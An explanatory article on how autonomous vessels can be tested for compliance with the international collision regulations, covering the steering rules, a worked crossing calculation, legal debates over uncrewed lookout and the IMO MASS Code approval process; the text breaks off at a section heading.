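# Verifying that autonomous vessels follow the international collision regulations

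## What do the collision regulations ask of a ship?

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) is the treaty that sets the traffic rules of the sea. It determines which of two approaching ships must keep clear and what the other must do in the meantime, and it also covers lookout, speed, lights and sound signals. Its drafters wrote for human mariners and left a great deal to their judgement. The rules now also matter for autonomous vessels, whose software can decide on manoeuvres without human intervention, whether or not people supervise it. Anyone who wants to verify such a vessel (to test whether it meets its technical requirements) first has to know what the requirements are, and only a few of those in the COLREGs are exact.

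Governments concluded the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs)* (1972) in London on 20 October 1972, and it entered into force on 15 July 1977, replacing a set of regulations from 1960. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and then another in the IMO's Assembly. It fails if more than a third of the states party to the convention object in time. The legal publisher i-law's copy of the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972) lists seven sets of amendments, adopted between 1981 and 2013. The 2013 set added a part on "verification of compliance", which provides for audits of governments but not tests of ships.

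Rule 1 applies the regulations to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. The IMO's current edition, *COLREG* (2026), defines a vessel as any water craft "used or capable of being used" for transport on water. The definition does not mention a crew, though lawyers disagree about how well the rest of the text fits a ship without one. Warships get no exemption from the steering rules. The only allowances are that a government may give them extra signal lights and may approve the closest practicable arrangement of lights and sound signals for a ship of unusual construction. The American statute in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* explicitly applies the rules to "all vessels, public and private".

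The IMO writes the rules but leaves enforcement to governments, as its *Implementation, Control and Coordination* explains. A government that accepts a convention makes it national law and, as the "flag state", enforces it on the ships that fly its flag. Other governments can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that fall short of the rules. Flag states vary in quality, and the IMO reports a highly significant difference in casualty and detention rates between flags with experienced surveyors and flags without them.

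Private bodies do much of the inspecting. Under IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, the flag state's officers or "recognised organisations" acting for it must survey each ship. Most of these organisations are classification societies, which grew out of a system London marine insurers devised about 250 years ago to judge the condition of ships. According to *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), a leaflet from their international association, IACS, a society writes its own technical rules, approves a ship's plans, surveys the ship during construction and in service, and issues certificates. IACS members cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. A classification society is therefore likely to examine any collision-avoidance software a shipowner wants approved, on its own behalf and often on the flag state's too.

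### Lookout, speed and risk

The steering rules fall into three groups: rules for any visibility, rules for vessels in sight of one another, and one rule for restricted visibility, such as fog. *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), from the American ocean and weather agency NOAA, contains a recent text of them.

Rule 5 requires a ship to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and every other means that suits the conditions, in order to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision.

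Rule 6 requires a "safe speed", at which the ship can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within an appropriate distance. The rule lists twelve factors to consider, such as visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and background light. Six of the twelve apply only to ships with radar, including the chance that radar misses a small boat. The rule gives no speed in knots and no formula for combining the factors, and the list is open-ended because these factors are only "among" those to consider.

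Rule 7 requires a ship to use all available means to find out whether a risk of collision exists. The ship must not make assumptions from scanty information, and if in doubt it must treat the risk as real. Under the rule's one concrete test, the risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not "appreciably change". The risk may also exist when the bearing clearly changes, for instance close to a very large vessel or a tow.

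Rule 8 describes how a ship should act to avoid a collision. It should act positively, "in ample time" and with good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough to be "readily apparent" to somebody watching by eye or on radar, so the rule discourages a series of small changes. The action must result in passing at a "safe distance", and the ship must keep checking that it is working until the other vessel is past and clear. With enough sea room, a change of course alone may be best, provided it does not create a new close encounter with another vessel. If necessary, the ship must slow down or stop. The rule gives no numerical values for "in ample time", "readily apparent" or "safe distance".

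Under Rule 2, nobody is excused for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires, even if no other rule mentions it. The rule also allows for departures from the rules that may be necessary to avoid immediate danger. A tester therefore cannot treat the other rules as a complete checklist, because a ship could be at fault even if it followed all of them, and could be justified in breaking one.

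### Who keeps clear

Rules 13 to 17 apply only when vessels are in sight of one another, which under the COLREGs means that one can observe the other visually. The rules cover three kinds of encounter. In two of them, one ship is the *give-way vessel*, which must keep out of the other's way, and the other is the *stand-on vessel*, which must at first keep its course and speed.

Rule 13, which covers overtaking, overrides the others. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the other's beam (the line straight out from the ship's side), which is more than 112.5 degrees from the bow. This is the only measured quantity in the eleven rules explained in this section, and it comes from the arcs of a ship's lights. The sidelights shine from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees abaft the beam, and the white sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees, so at night an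 overtaking vessel sees the sternlight and neither sidelight. The overtaking vessel must keep clear, and a navigator who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking must assume that it is. The duty lasts until the ship is "finally past and clear", however the bearing changes in between. A computer therefore has to know how the encounter began, and could get this wrong if it looked only at the two ships' present positions.

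Rule 14 covers two power-driven vessels that meet head-on, on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses". Both must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. Unlike Rule 13, the rule sets no angle to define "nearly", but at night the navigator can look for both of the other ship's sidelights, or for its masthead lights in a line or nearly so. Here too, a ship that is unsure must assume that the situation is head-on.

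In a crossing, Rule 15 makes the power-driven vessel that has the other on its own starboard side the give-way vessel, and tells its navigator to avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. Rule 16 then requires every give-way vessel to take "early and substantial" action. (These roles assume two ordinary power-driven vessels. A separate rule makes such a vessel keep clear of sailing vessels, of vessels engaged in fishing and of vessels that cannot manoeuvre properly.)

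Rule 17, on the stand-on vessel, has three stages.

1. The vessel *must keep* its course and speed. The give-way vessel can then plan around it.
2. It *may act* once it "becomes apparent" that the give-way vessel is failing to do what the rules require of it. In a crossing it should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. The give-way vessel may yet turn to starboard, and the two turns would bring the ships together.
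3. It *must act* once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision on its own. Mariners call this stage *in extremis*. The stand-on vessel must then take whatever action will best help.

The give-way vessel's duty continues through all three stages. The second stage was a deliberate change in 1972. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new rule would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than the old one had. The change did not set a distance or a time at which one stage passes into the next. An engineer could at least estimate the boundary between the second and third stages, since it depends on how fast both ships can turn and stop. The boundary between the first and second is harder to calculate because it depends on what has "become apparent" to somebody.

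Rule 19 applies to vessels that are not in sight of one another in or near fog, heavy rain or other conditions that restrict visibility. It does not assign one vessel to give way and the other to stand on. Any ship that detects another by radar alone, and finds a close-quarters situation developing, must take avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it should not turn to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, or turn towards a vessel abeam or behind. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must generally slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer.

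### A crossing, worked through

Navigators and software both measure "risk of collision" with two numbers. The *closest point of approach* (CPA) is the smallest distance between two vessels if neither manoeuvres, and the TCPA is the time until they reach it. Both are calculated from the motion of one vessel relative to the other.

Take the vessel under test, called *own ship*, steering north at 12 knots. The *target ship*, the vessel it meets, is 5 nautical miles to the east and 6 to the north, and steers west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the target's starting position relative to own ship is $r_0=(5,6)$. Its relative velocity is its own velocity minus own ship's:

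$$v=(-12,0)-(0,12)=(-12,-12)\ \text{knots}$$

After $t$ hours the target lies at $r_0+vt$, and the squared distance is

$$d^2=|r_0|^2+2t\,(r_0\cdot v)+t^2|v|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of closest approach:

$$\text{TCPA}=-\frac{r_0\cdot v}{|v|^2}=\frac{132}{288}\ \text{hours}=27.5\ \text{minutes}$$

By then the target has moved 5.5 miles west and 5.5 miles south relative to own ship, which puts it at $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. The CPA is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}$, or about 0.71 nautical miles. (A negative TCPA would mean that the ships are already drawing apart. With identical courses and speeds the formula breaks down, since the distance never changes.)

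| Minutes | Target relative to own ship (nautical miles) | Distance (nautical miles) | Bearing (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 east, 6 north | 7.8 | 040 |
| 5 | 4 east, 5 north | 6.4 | 039 |
| 10 | 3 east, 4 north | 5.0 | 037 |
| 15 | 2 east, 3 north | 3.6 | 034 |
| 20 | 1 east, 2 north | 2.2 | 027 |
| 25 | 1 north | 1.0 | 000 |
| 27.5 | 0.5 west, 0.5 north | 0.7 | 315 |
| 30 | 1 west | 1.0 | 270 |

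After 25 minutes, the target crosses one mile ahead of own ship. Own ship lies about 50 degrees to the left of the target's bow, well outside the overtaking sector, and the courses are far from reciprocal, so this is a crossing. Own ship has the target on its starboard side, so it must give way if a risk of collision exists.

Navigators judge whether risk of collision exists partly from the target's bearing, which would stay constant on a true collision course because the target would move straight towards own ship. Here it drifts from about 040 to 034 degrees in the first quarter of an hour, and by only about one degree in the first five minutes. Rule 7 gives no figure for "appreciably", so two competent navigators could disagree about whether six degrees is enough. Given the rule's clause on doubt, a careful navigator would treat the risk as real and give way. The CPA also requires judgement.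 It is 0.71 miles, which is about 1,300 metres, or four lengths of a 320-metre tanker, and whether that is a "safe distance" under Rule 8 depends on the ships, the weather and the water around them. The regulations give no minimum CPA, so masters commonly set one in their standing orders.

The arithmetic also shows why avoiding action should be early and substantial. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, keeping its speed, the CPA grows to about 2.7 miles and own ship passes behind the target. The same turn gives a CPA of 1.6 miles if made after 15 minutes, and 1.2 miles if made after 20. (These figures assume an instant turn; a loaded tanker would pass closer.) A turn of 5 degrees at the start would raise the CPA to just over one mile, which might be enough, but the people on the target's bridge could easily miss it. They would then have to decide whether own ship was failing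 to act, and therefore whether Rule 17 allowed them to manoeuvre.

In fog, with the same geometry but each ship tracking the other by radar alone, neither would stand on. Both would have to take avoiding action, and since each has the other forward of the beam, both should avoid turning to port.

A third ship can make the rules contradict each other. Suppose own ship must alter course for the original target, but another vessel is approaching from the port side on a collision course. Own ship is the stand-on vessel towards that second vessel and must keep its course. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) restrict their method to two vessels because, they note, the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts. A human navigator would rely on Rule 2 and good seamanship.

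### The parts of an autonomous vessel

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch keeps a lookout, plots, judges and orders the turn. An autonomous vessel divides this work among components. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) uses the usual engineering division into navigation, guidance and control. "Navigation" here means only estimating the vessel's position and motion, which is narrower than what a mariner means by the word.

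*Sensing* uses satellite positioning and inertial sensors to locate the vessel, and radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect what is around it. The vessel can also receive Automatic Identification System (AIS) messages, which many ships broadcast by radio to report their identity, position, course and speed. Regulations require AIS only on ships of certain sizes, so a small boat may not broadcast. The messages can also be late, noisy or too infrequent for crowded water.

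*Tracking* joins successive detections into one moving object with a course and a speed. The computed CPA can be no more accurate than the track. In the crossing above, an error of up to 5 degrees in the target's estimated course could put the computed CPA anywhere between 0.37 and 1.05 miles. A CPA of 0.37 miles would alarm most navigators, but 1.05 miles might not. The collision-avoidance software that uses the CPA would be working correctly in either case.

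The *collision-avoidance system* decides when and how the vessel manoeuvres for other traffic. It is part of guidance, which plans the path. Long-range planning finds a route around charted obstacles, and short-range planning adjusts it as traffic appears. Most of the COLREGs apply to short-range planning. *Control* then turns the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands. Some designs combine these parts. Waltz and Okhrin trained a single neural network that converts AIS data directly into a rudder angle, so a tester has no intermediate decision to inspect.

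The last part is *remote supervision*, where people often confuse remote operation with autonomous operation. A person elsewhere controls a ship under remote operation, while software controls one under autonomous operation, and either ship can sail with or without people on board. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for merchant ships, distinguishes the two. It reserves "autonomous" for processes and equipment designed and verified to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. It defines "remote operation" as operation from outside the ship, and calls the place where a qualified remote operator does this a *remote operations centre*.

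Software and people can also share a single task. In work for the European Maritime Safety Agency, DNV GL, a classification society now called DNV, divided navigation into detecting a condition, analysing it, and planning and controlling the action. Software might detect and analyse while a person decides. DNV's later ship categories allow for such mixtures. They range from remote control through decision support and supervised autonomy to full autonomy, and separately indicate whether the ship is controlled from on board, from ashore or from both, according to The Mover's *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping* (2025).

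For the COLREGs, it matters who makes the judgement. A remote operator who watches a target's bearing drift from 040 to 034 degrees can decide on the spot whether the change is appreciable, much as an officer on the bridge would, if the cameras and radio link are good enough. When software decides, somebody must already have settled what counts as appreciable, either in the code or through training.

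## Do the rules apply to a ship with nobody aboard?

Testing collision-avoidance software against the COLREGs requires knowing which of the duties software can perform. If a camera can legally keep a lookout, a tester can measure how well it does so. But if only a person can keep one, no software test will establish compliance, and the tester has to examine a remote operator, the video link and the handover of control. The treaty does not settle the matter directly, because its drafters had no reason to address it in 1972.

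### What counts as a vessel

An uncrewed container ship plainly qualifies as a vessel under the treaty, because the definition depends on whether a craft can serve as transport on water, not on whether it has a crew. A two-metre research drone is a harder case, since it carries only its own instruments and arguably transports nothing. But excluding it would be strange for a treaty about preventing collisions, because the drone and other ships would then owe each other no duty under the steering rules.

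The rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters apply only when one vessel "can be observed visually" from the other. If a crewed ship meets an uncrewed one in clear weather, the officer on the crewed ship can see the other vessel, so on a literal reading the rules apply to both. When two uncrewed ships meet in clear weather, those rules would not apply unless a camera can observe "visually", and nor would Rule 19, which applies only in restricted visibility. The ships would then have almost no guidance on who gives way, which is a good reason to let cameras count. A simulator that contains only positions and speeds does not model visibility, so a tester has to decide at what range, and in what weather, two simulated vessels are in sight of each other.

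### Lookout by camera and microphone

Rule 5 requires sight and hearing "as well as" other means, so radar and AIS alone do not satisfy it under any interpretation. The dispute is about whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing.

*Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* (L. He, 2024) reports that most academics think technology can meet Rule 5's look-out requirement. Part of the argument is that the rule places the duty on "every vessel" and mentions neither master nor crew. Another part is that the rule's stated purpose is a full appraisal of the situation, which good sensors might achieve better than a tired officer.

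L. He disagrees, partly because of the rule's history. The 1960 regulations and earlier versions dealt with lookout in a clause that denied the master and crew any excuse for neglecting it. On this view, the duty always belonged to them, and "vessel" in Rule 5 should include the seamen aboard. The history can also support the opposite view, since the 1972 drafters gave lookout its own rule and addressed it to the vessel.

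The practical objections are stronger. An officer watches every ship nearby, even those that pose no danger yet, because ship A may turn to avoid ship B and move into the path of the officer's ship. Radar has blind zones, and rain, waves and military equipment can interfere with it. In poor visibility a master may send the bosun to the bow to help with the lookout, and bridge windows have wipers and heating to keep them clear. A remote operator has none of this direct contact with the surroundings. If the software hands over to that operator in the middle of an encounter, the operator needs time to understand the situation. In L. He's view, it is doubtful that anyone is keeping an uninterrupted lookout during that time.

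A tester can turn most of these objections into measurements, such as the range at which the cameras detect a wooden fishing boat with a weak radar echo, whether the microphones pick up a fog signal and identify its direction correctly, and how long tracking continues with spray on the lens. Tests like these cannot settle the legal argument about who owes the duty, because on the strict view a vessel could detect everything a good officer would and still have no lookout.

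Remote operation partly avoids the problem because a person is still looking, through a screen. Under IMO's new MASS Code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). One delegation replied that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this. Remote operation also does little to solve the problem when the operator supervises the ship without watching continuously.

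### Good seamanship and responsibility

Rule 2 uses the "ordinary practice of seamen" as its standard for precautions. Software is not a seaman, and some of what seamen know comes from years at sea and isn't written down. The counterargument is that Rule 2 concerns conduct, so a vessel that slows down where a competent mariner would has taken the precaution, however the decision was made.

That argument needs a reasonably stable practice to compare the software with, but L. He gives some evidence that there is none in hard cases. In the study, 31 people, mostly masters and mates but also pilots, maritime lawyers and officials, considered a dilemma. A large ship is in a narrow channel, and a small vessel that is ignoring the COLREGs is in its way. The ship can either hit the small vessel or steer clear and risk running aground.

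- Masters of oil and chemical tankers answered that, in an extreme case, the master of a fully loaded supertanker would ram the small vessel. Such a ship can carry 300,000 tonnes of oil, steers badly and might spill its cargo if it grounded.
- Two masters of bulk carriers and container ships would not run aground either, but would slow down as far as possible to limit the damage.
- Ten second and third mates were almost unanimous in preferring to run aground.
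- A maritime lawyer advised slowing down in compliance with the COLREGs, but doubted that a drastic reduction of speed in a narrow channel was good seamanship.

Four of the 31 did not reply, and people may act differently on a real bridge. Even so, a tester who asks a panel of experts what a good seaman would do should expect the answer to depend on who is on the panel. Experts may agree well enough on routine encounters to provide a benchmark, but the questionnaire did not cover those.

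Rule 2 also provides that nothing in the rules exonerates "any vessel, or the owner, master or crew thereof" from the consequences of neglect. This still covers the owner when no master or crew is aboard. It does not mention the manufacturer or programmer, though national law may hold them responsible on other grounds. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag state to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, but does not specify where they must be.

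The IMO has partly answered this question in its MASS Code, which provides that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from a late draft and found this hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of "autonomous", which excludes human intervention. She questions whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since software can decide without intervention while a person keeps the power to intervene. But if the master's ability to intervene is part of how the ship complies, a tester must also check whether the master gets the alarm, understands it and acts in time.

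Other questions of responsibility remain unsettled. At the May 2026 session of the Maritime Safety Committee, one state argued for emphasising liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. IMO records that the committee also saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. A remote operations centre may be in a different country from the ship's flag state, which raises the question of who supervises it. According to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the organisation's Legal Committee left that to be worked out as autonomous ships develop and real cases arise.

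### Can an uncrewed ship claim special status?

The COLREGs relieve some vessels of the duty to keep clear. Under the definitions that My Sailing Course reproduces, a vessel *not under command* cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of "some exceptional circumstance", such as a failed engine or jammed rudder. A vessel *restricted in her ability to manoeuvre* cannot do so because of "the nature of her work", such as laying a cable, dredging or surveying.

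Under Rule 18, ordinary power-driven vessels and sailing vessels must keep out of the way of vessels not under command and vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, and fishing vessels must do so as far as possible. A vessel not under command must show two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. A vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre must show red, white and red lights at night and a ball, a diamond and a ball by day. Vessels under 12 metres long need not show these signals unless they are engaged in diving operations, so the crews of other ships may be unable to see that a small drone has a problem.

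An uncrewed ship in working order is neither "not under command" nor "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre". It can manoeuvre, and its owner normally runs it without a crew, so the lack of a crew is not an exceptional circumstance. Carrying cargo without a crew is not work that restricts its manoeuvring either. An uncrewed survey vessel may well qualify as restricted while it is surveying, but so would a crewed one doing the same work. A general exemption would also work badly, because every crewed ship would have to keep clear of every uncrewed one, and when two uncrewed ships met, Rule 18 would not require either to give way. The MASS Code likewise gives a MASS no privilege over conventional ships.

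A harder case is a ship in a *fallback state*, a predefined state it enters when it can no longer stay within its approved capabilities and limits. If the ship has lost all propulsion, it drifts and cannot keep clear of anyone, so it is not under command, just as a crewed ship would be. But if the engine and rudder work and the ship stops and waits because its cameras have failed and its radio link is down, it can physically manoeuvre but cannot tell what manoeuvre the rules require. Whether that makes it "unable to manoeuvre as required" is open to argument.

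This state seems able to count as exceptional even though the designers planned for it, since shipowners plan for engine failures too. A more serious concern is that a broad reading would reward poor equipment, because a ship with fragile sensors could repeatedly shift its duties onto other ships. Under the Code, the fallback response should itself avoid harm to other ships, which limits the scope for this.

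Without waiting for a court to rule, testers can trigger each failure and check that the vessel shows the red lights when, and only when, it has lost the ability to manoeuvre. They can also have the target ship show the signals and check that the vessel under test recognises them and keeps clear, even if the geometry would otherwise make it the stand-on vessel.

### Marking an uncrewed ship

A more modest idea is a light, shape or radio signal that identifies a ship as autonomous without giving it any privilege. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) surveyed licensed deck officers, who are qualified to keep a navigational watch. The officers compared the existing rules with proposed amendments, assuming that some ships in the traffic had nobody aboard. The study concluded that MASS should be identifiable. This would help an officer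 judge whether anybody on the other ship's bridge can answer a radio call, and how the ship is likely to behave.

Rule 1, as Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)* reproduces it, already lets governments prescribe additional signal lights for warships, and Rule 20 allows any vessel to show extra lights that nobody could mistake for the prescribed ones. A signal with the same meaning everywhere would have to be agreed through the IMO. Hannaford and colleagues describe a voluntary British code of practice that recommends that MASS carry the proper sound signals and shapes.

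Marking autonomous ships with a light has problems, however. The light's meaning would be unclear, because a ship may switch from autonomous to remote operation during a voyage and may have people aboard throughout. Even if the light changed nobody's duties, other navigators might react to it. Some might give the ship a needlessly wide berth when they should hold their course and speed, while others might cut across its bow, expecting the software to give way. Either reaction would make the encounter less predictable and complicate testing, since testers would learn little from trials with an unmarked vessel about how crews treat a marked one.

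### Interpret the rules or amend them?

The IMO examined these questions in its *regulatory scoping exercise*, a review of how its treaties would apply to autonomous ships. The Marshall Islands reviewed the COLREGs with support from China, Japan, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the United States, and the Maritime Safety Committee approved the overall outcome in May 2021. For each of four degrees of autonomy, reviewers considered whether it would be suitable to interpret the existing treaty (or use an equivalent arrangement it already permits), amend it or write a new one. Hannaford and colleagues summarise the findings for the COLREGs.

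| Degree | Ship | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew aboard, with automated processes and decision support | Interpretation or equivalence |
| 2 | Remotely controlled, with seafarers aboard | Interpretation, amendment or both |
| 3 | Remotely controlled, with nobody aboard | Interpretation, amendment or both |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Amendment |

The exercise ranked the COLREGs as a high-priority treaty. It found potential gaps in their terminology, in the role of the master, and in lights, shapes and sound signals. The remote operator's responsibility became an issue from degree 2, and distress signals became one from degree 3. The exercise recommended keeping as much of the current text as possible for the two degrees that can leave a ship without a crew. Its recommendations were about method and did not change any rule.

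The IMO has since left the rules unchanged. The MASS Code it adopted in May 2026 requires autonomous cargo ships to comply with the COLREGs, and the IMO report on that session records no decision to amend them for MASS. *NCSR 13 Brief* (2026), a summary by the American classification society ABS, lists no such change among the main results of the navigation sub-committee's June meeting. The question could well return as the IMO develops a mandatory version of the Code, work it has assigned to six sub-committees. It aims to adopt that version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, though several delegations thought 2036 more realistic.

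Outside the IMO, opinions range from keeping the rules as written to changing them. Hannaford and colleagues cite Perera and a co-author for the view that autonomous ships should follow the existing rules, because the first ones will sail among crewed ships. This argument is strong because collision avoidance depends on each ship predicting what the other will do, and a second set of rules would force every crew to work out which set applied before acting. If the existing rules apply, a tester can hold software to the same outward behaviour as a human crew, but somebody still has to decide what "early" or "substantial" means in the test.

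Others would keep the text and have the IMO or governments explain it. Ringbom has called for guidance and clarification. A 2020 report for Finland's transport ministry found that clarifying parts of the COLREGs would help, and listed the rules on good seamanship, lookout and safe speed among those that cause difficulties. In the report, MASS are still expected to comply like any crewed vessel. An official interpretation that cameras can satisfy Rule 5, for example, would replace a legal doubt with a measurable performance requirement. It would also avoid the votes and objection period that an amendment needs. But a court in another country might not follow it.

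Komianos, Hirst and Rivkin, among others, think the rules must be amended because MASS cannot fully comply with them as written. If "sight", "master" and "seamen" refer to people, only new treaty text, not guidance, can remove the problem. Few seem to want a large rewrite. Zhou and colleagues favour amendment without substantial change, and the deck officers surveyed supported minor changes to terms and definitions but opposed numerical limits. Officers with more experience were slightly more open to change. If the rules were amended, testers would have to revise the requirements and perhaps repeat tests that a vessel had already passed.

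L. He goes further, proposing that the IMO hold off applying the COLREGs directly to MASS until it has fully considered their safety. In the meantime, pilots would guide them over longer distances near ports, and authorities would rely more on traffic-management law. This might work in a harbour approach, but there is no pilot on the open sea, where a crewed ship that met a MASS would still need to know which should give way.

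## What must an autonomous merchant ship show to be approved?

The COLREGs apply to autonomous ships unchanged for now, so a shipowner who wants to run one must persuade a government that the ship can follow them. The MASS Code sets out how to do this. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July. The first two parts cover procedures and general principles. The third part, which includes navigation, is "goal-based", meaning that it describes the results a ship should achieve and leaves the means to the designer.

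The Code is not mandatory, so almost every provision uses "should". Its requirements bind a shipowner only if the flag state makes them conditions of approval. The COLREGs bind the ship by treaty, whether or not its flag state uses the Code.

### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on how merchant ships are built and equipped. It does not cover passenger ships, cargo high-speed craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service, so neither a navy's USV nor a government research drone needs a certificate under it. The resolution separately invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume).

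Even for a cargo ship, the Code applies only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship counts as a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, so more automation does not in itself make it one. "Augments" is broad enough that a flag state could reasonably decide either way about software that only advises the officer of the watch. The Code applies to each function separately, so a ship with engineers aboard and software running the bridge would need approval for its navigation.

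A MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, so an applicant's safety case cannot depend on other ships keeping clear when the COLREGs do not require them to.

### From first design to certificate

The applicant, which the Code calls the "submitter", starts with a *concept of operations*. This document describes what the ship will do, where, and which people and systems will be involved. Approval then takes five steps.

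1. *Preliminary design development.* The applicant submits the concept of operations, early design documents, a high-level risk assessment and a draft "approval basis", which records what the ship will have to demonstrate.
2. *Preliminary design approval.* The applicant adds a fuller risk assessment, a summary of which tasks belong to people and which to software, an analysis of departures from existing rules, and a verification and validation plan. By the end of this step the design should be clear enough to determine performance criteria that tests can check.
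3. *Testing, simulation and other methods.* The applicant carries out the plan, sending each test procedure to the flag state beforehand and a report afterwards.
4. *Final approval.* The applicant links the evidence to the plan, summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and declares that it has met the approval basis. After an initial survey, the flag state or a recognised organisation issues a MASS Safety Certificate.
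5. *Operation.* Surveyors return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. If a change alters the concept of operations, the applicant repeats the part of the risk assessment it affects.

The steps can overlap, and a flag state may accept a different process. A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

The Code does not specify how many of the old tests to repeat after a software update. Its examples of changes that may call for an extra survey include updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. An update that made the ship turn two minutes later might affect none of these, although it would change every encounter. But the list is open-ended, and the Code separately requires a review of the concept of operations after any software change, so a careful flag state could insist on new tests.

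A ship needs full-scale tests to get a full certificate, but it also needs some form of approval to go to sea for them. The Code therefore allows the flag state to issue a *provisional certificate* once the applicant has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate covers a stated period and test area. During the tests the ship should have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. This could mean having a crew on the bridge, ready to take over.

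According to IMO's record of the May session, there was some uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. It gives no role to the country where the tests take place, though one state at the session reiterated its right to regulate the entry of MASS into its own waters.

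Section 9.12 requires a structured procedure of detailed simulation, component testing, integration testing and system testing. Remote operators should take part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before the ship gets its certificates. Annex 1 recommends simulations or model tests before the first full-scale test, but does not allow simulation to replace it. This is sensible, because a simulator can stage near-collisions that nobody would attempt with real ships, but testing how a ship's radar performs in heavy rain requires the real ship. The Code sets no minimum number of encounters for simulations or full-scale tests.

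### Limits, fallback states and people

Approval covers a ship only within its *operational envelope*, the stated capabilities and limits within which it can operate safely. The envelope includes the area of operation, traffic, weather, radio coverage and the division of work between people and software. Each autonomous system also has its own *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it works as intended, and should be able to detect when it has left them.

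| Situation | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Carry on |
| Degraded state | One system is outside its design domain, but the ship as a whole is still within its envelope | Carry on, with an alert if the system is critical |
| Fallback state | The ship can no longer stay within its envelope | Carry out a predefined response and notify the operators |
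| Beyond fallback | The ship has deviated further than any predefined fallback state allows for | Activate a contingency plan |

If its infrared camera fails, a ship might be in a degraded state on a clear afternoon but in a fallback state at night among small fishing boats. The applicant has to define in advance when each state applies.

Annex 2, a template for the concept of operations, gives the example of a traffic limit of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, where the applicant has to supply X. The ship also needs time to react when traffic exceeds the limit. If two ships cross at right angles, each at 12 knots, with a CPA of 0.71 nautical miles, the target ship comes within six miles about 21 minutes before the closest approach. If it is one ship too many, own ship leaves its envelope at that moment and has those 21 minutes to carry out its fallback response and stay clear.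 If the response is to call a remote operator who needs five minutes to understand the situation, the ships will be about 4.6 miles apart when the operator is ready to act.

Stopping is another possible fallback response. It may be a good way for a give-way vessel to keep clear, but a stand-on vessel that stops breaks its duty under Rule 17 to keep its course and speed, perhaps just as the other ship is turning to pass behind it. The Code requires that the fallback response be testable and avoid harm to other ships, but it does not mention this conflict. Testers should therefore trigger the same failure both when the ship is the give-way vessel and when it is the stand-on vessel.

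Under the provisions on human oversight, the crew or remote operators in charge should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Read literally, this is close to impossible in the last minutes of a close crossing, when any change of control carries some risk. Another provision makes it more workable by giving operators "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before taking over. Rule 8 of the COLREGs also uses "ample time", but neither text defines it in minutes.

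The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls and immediate in effect. The Code does not limit how many ships one person may supervise. It gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship, for which adding a second might require a review of the original assumptions.

Part of the industry now describes its aims with the same emphasis on supervision. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships to a "more realistic spectrum" of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation.

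### What the Code requires on collision avoidance

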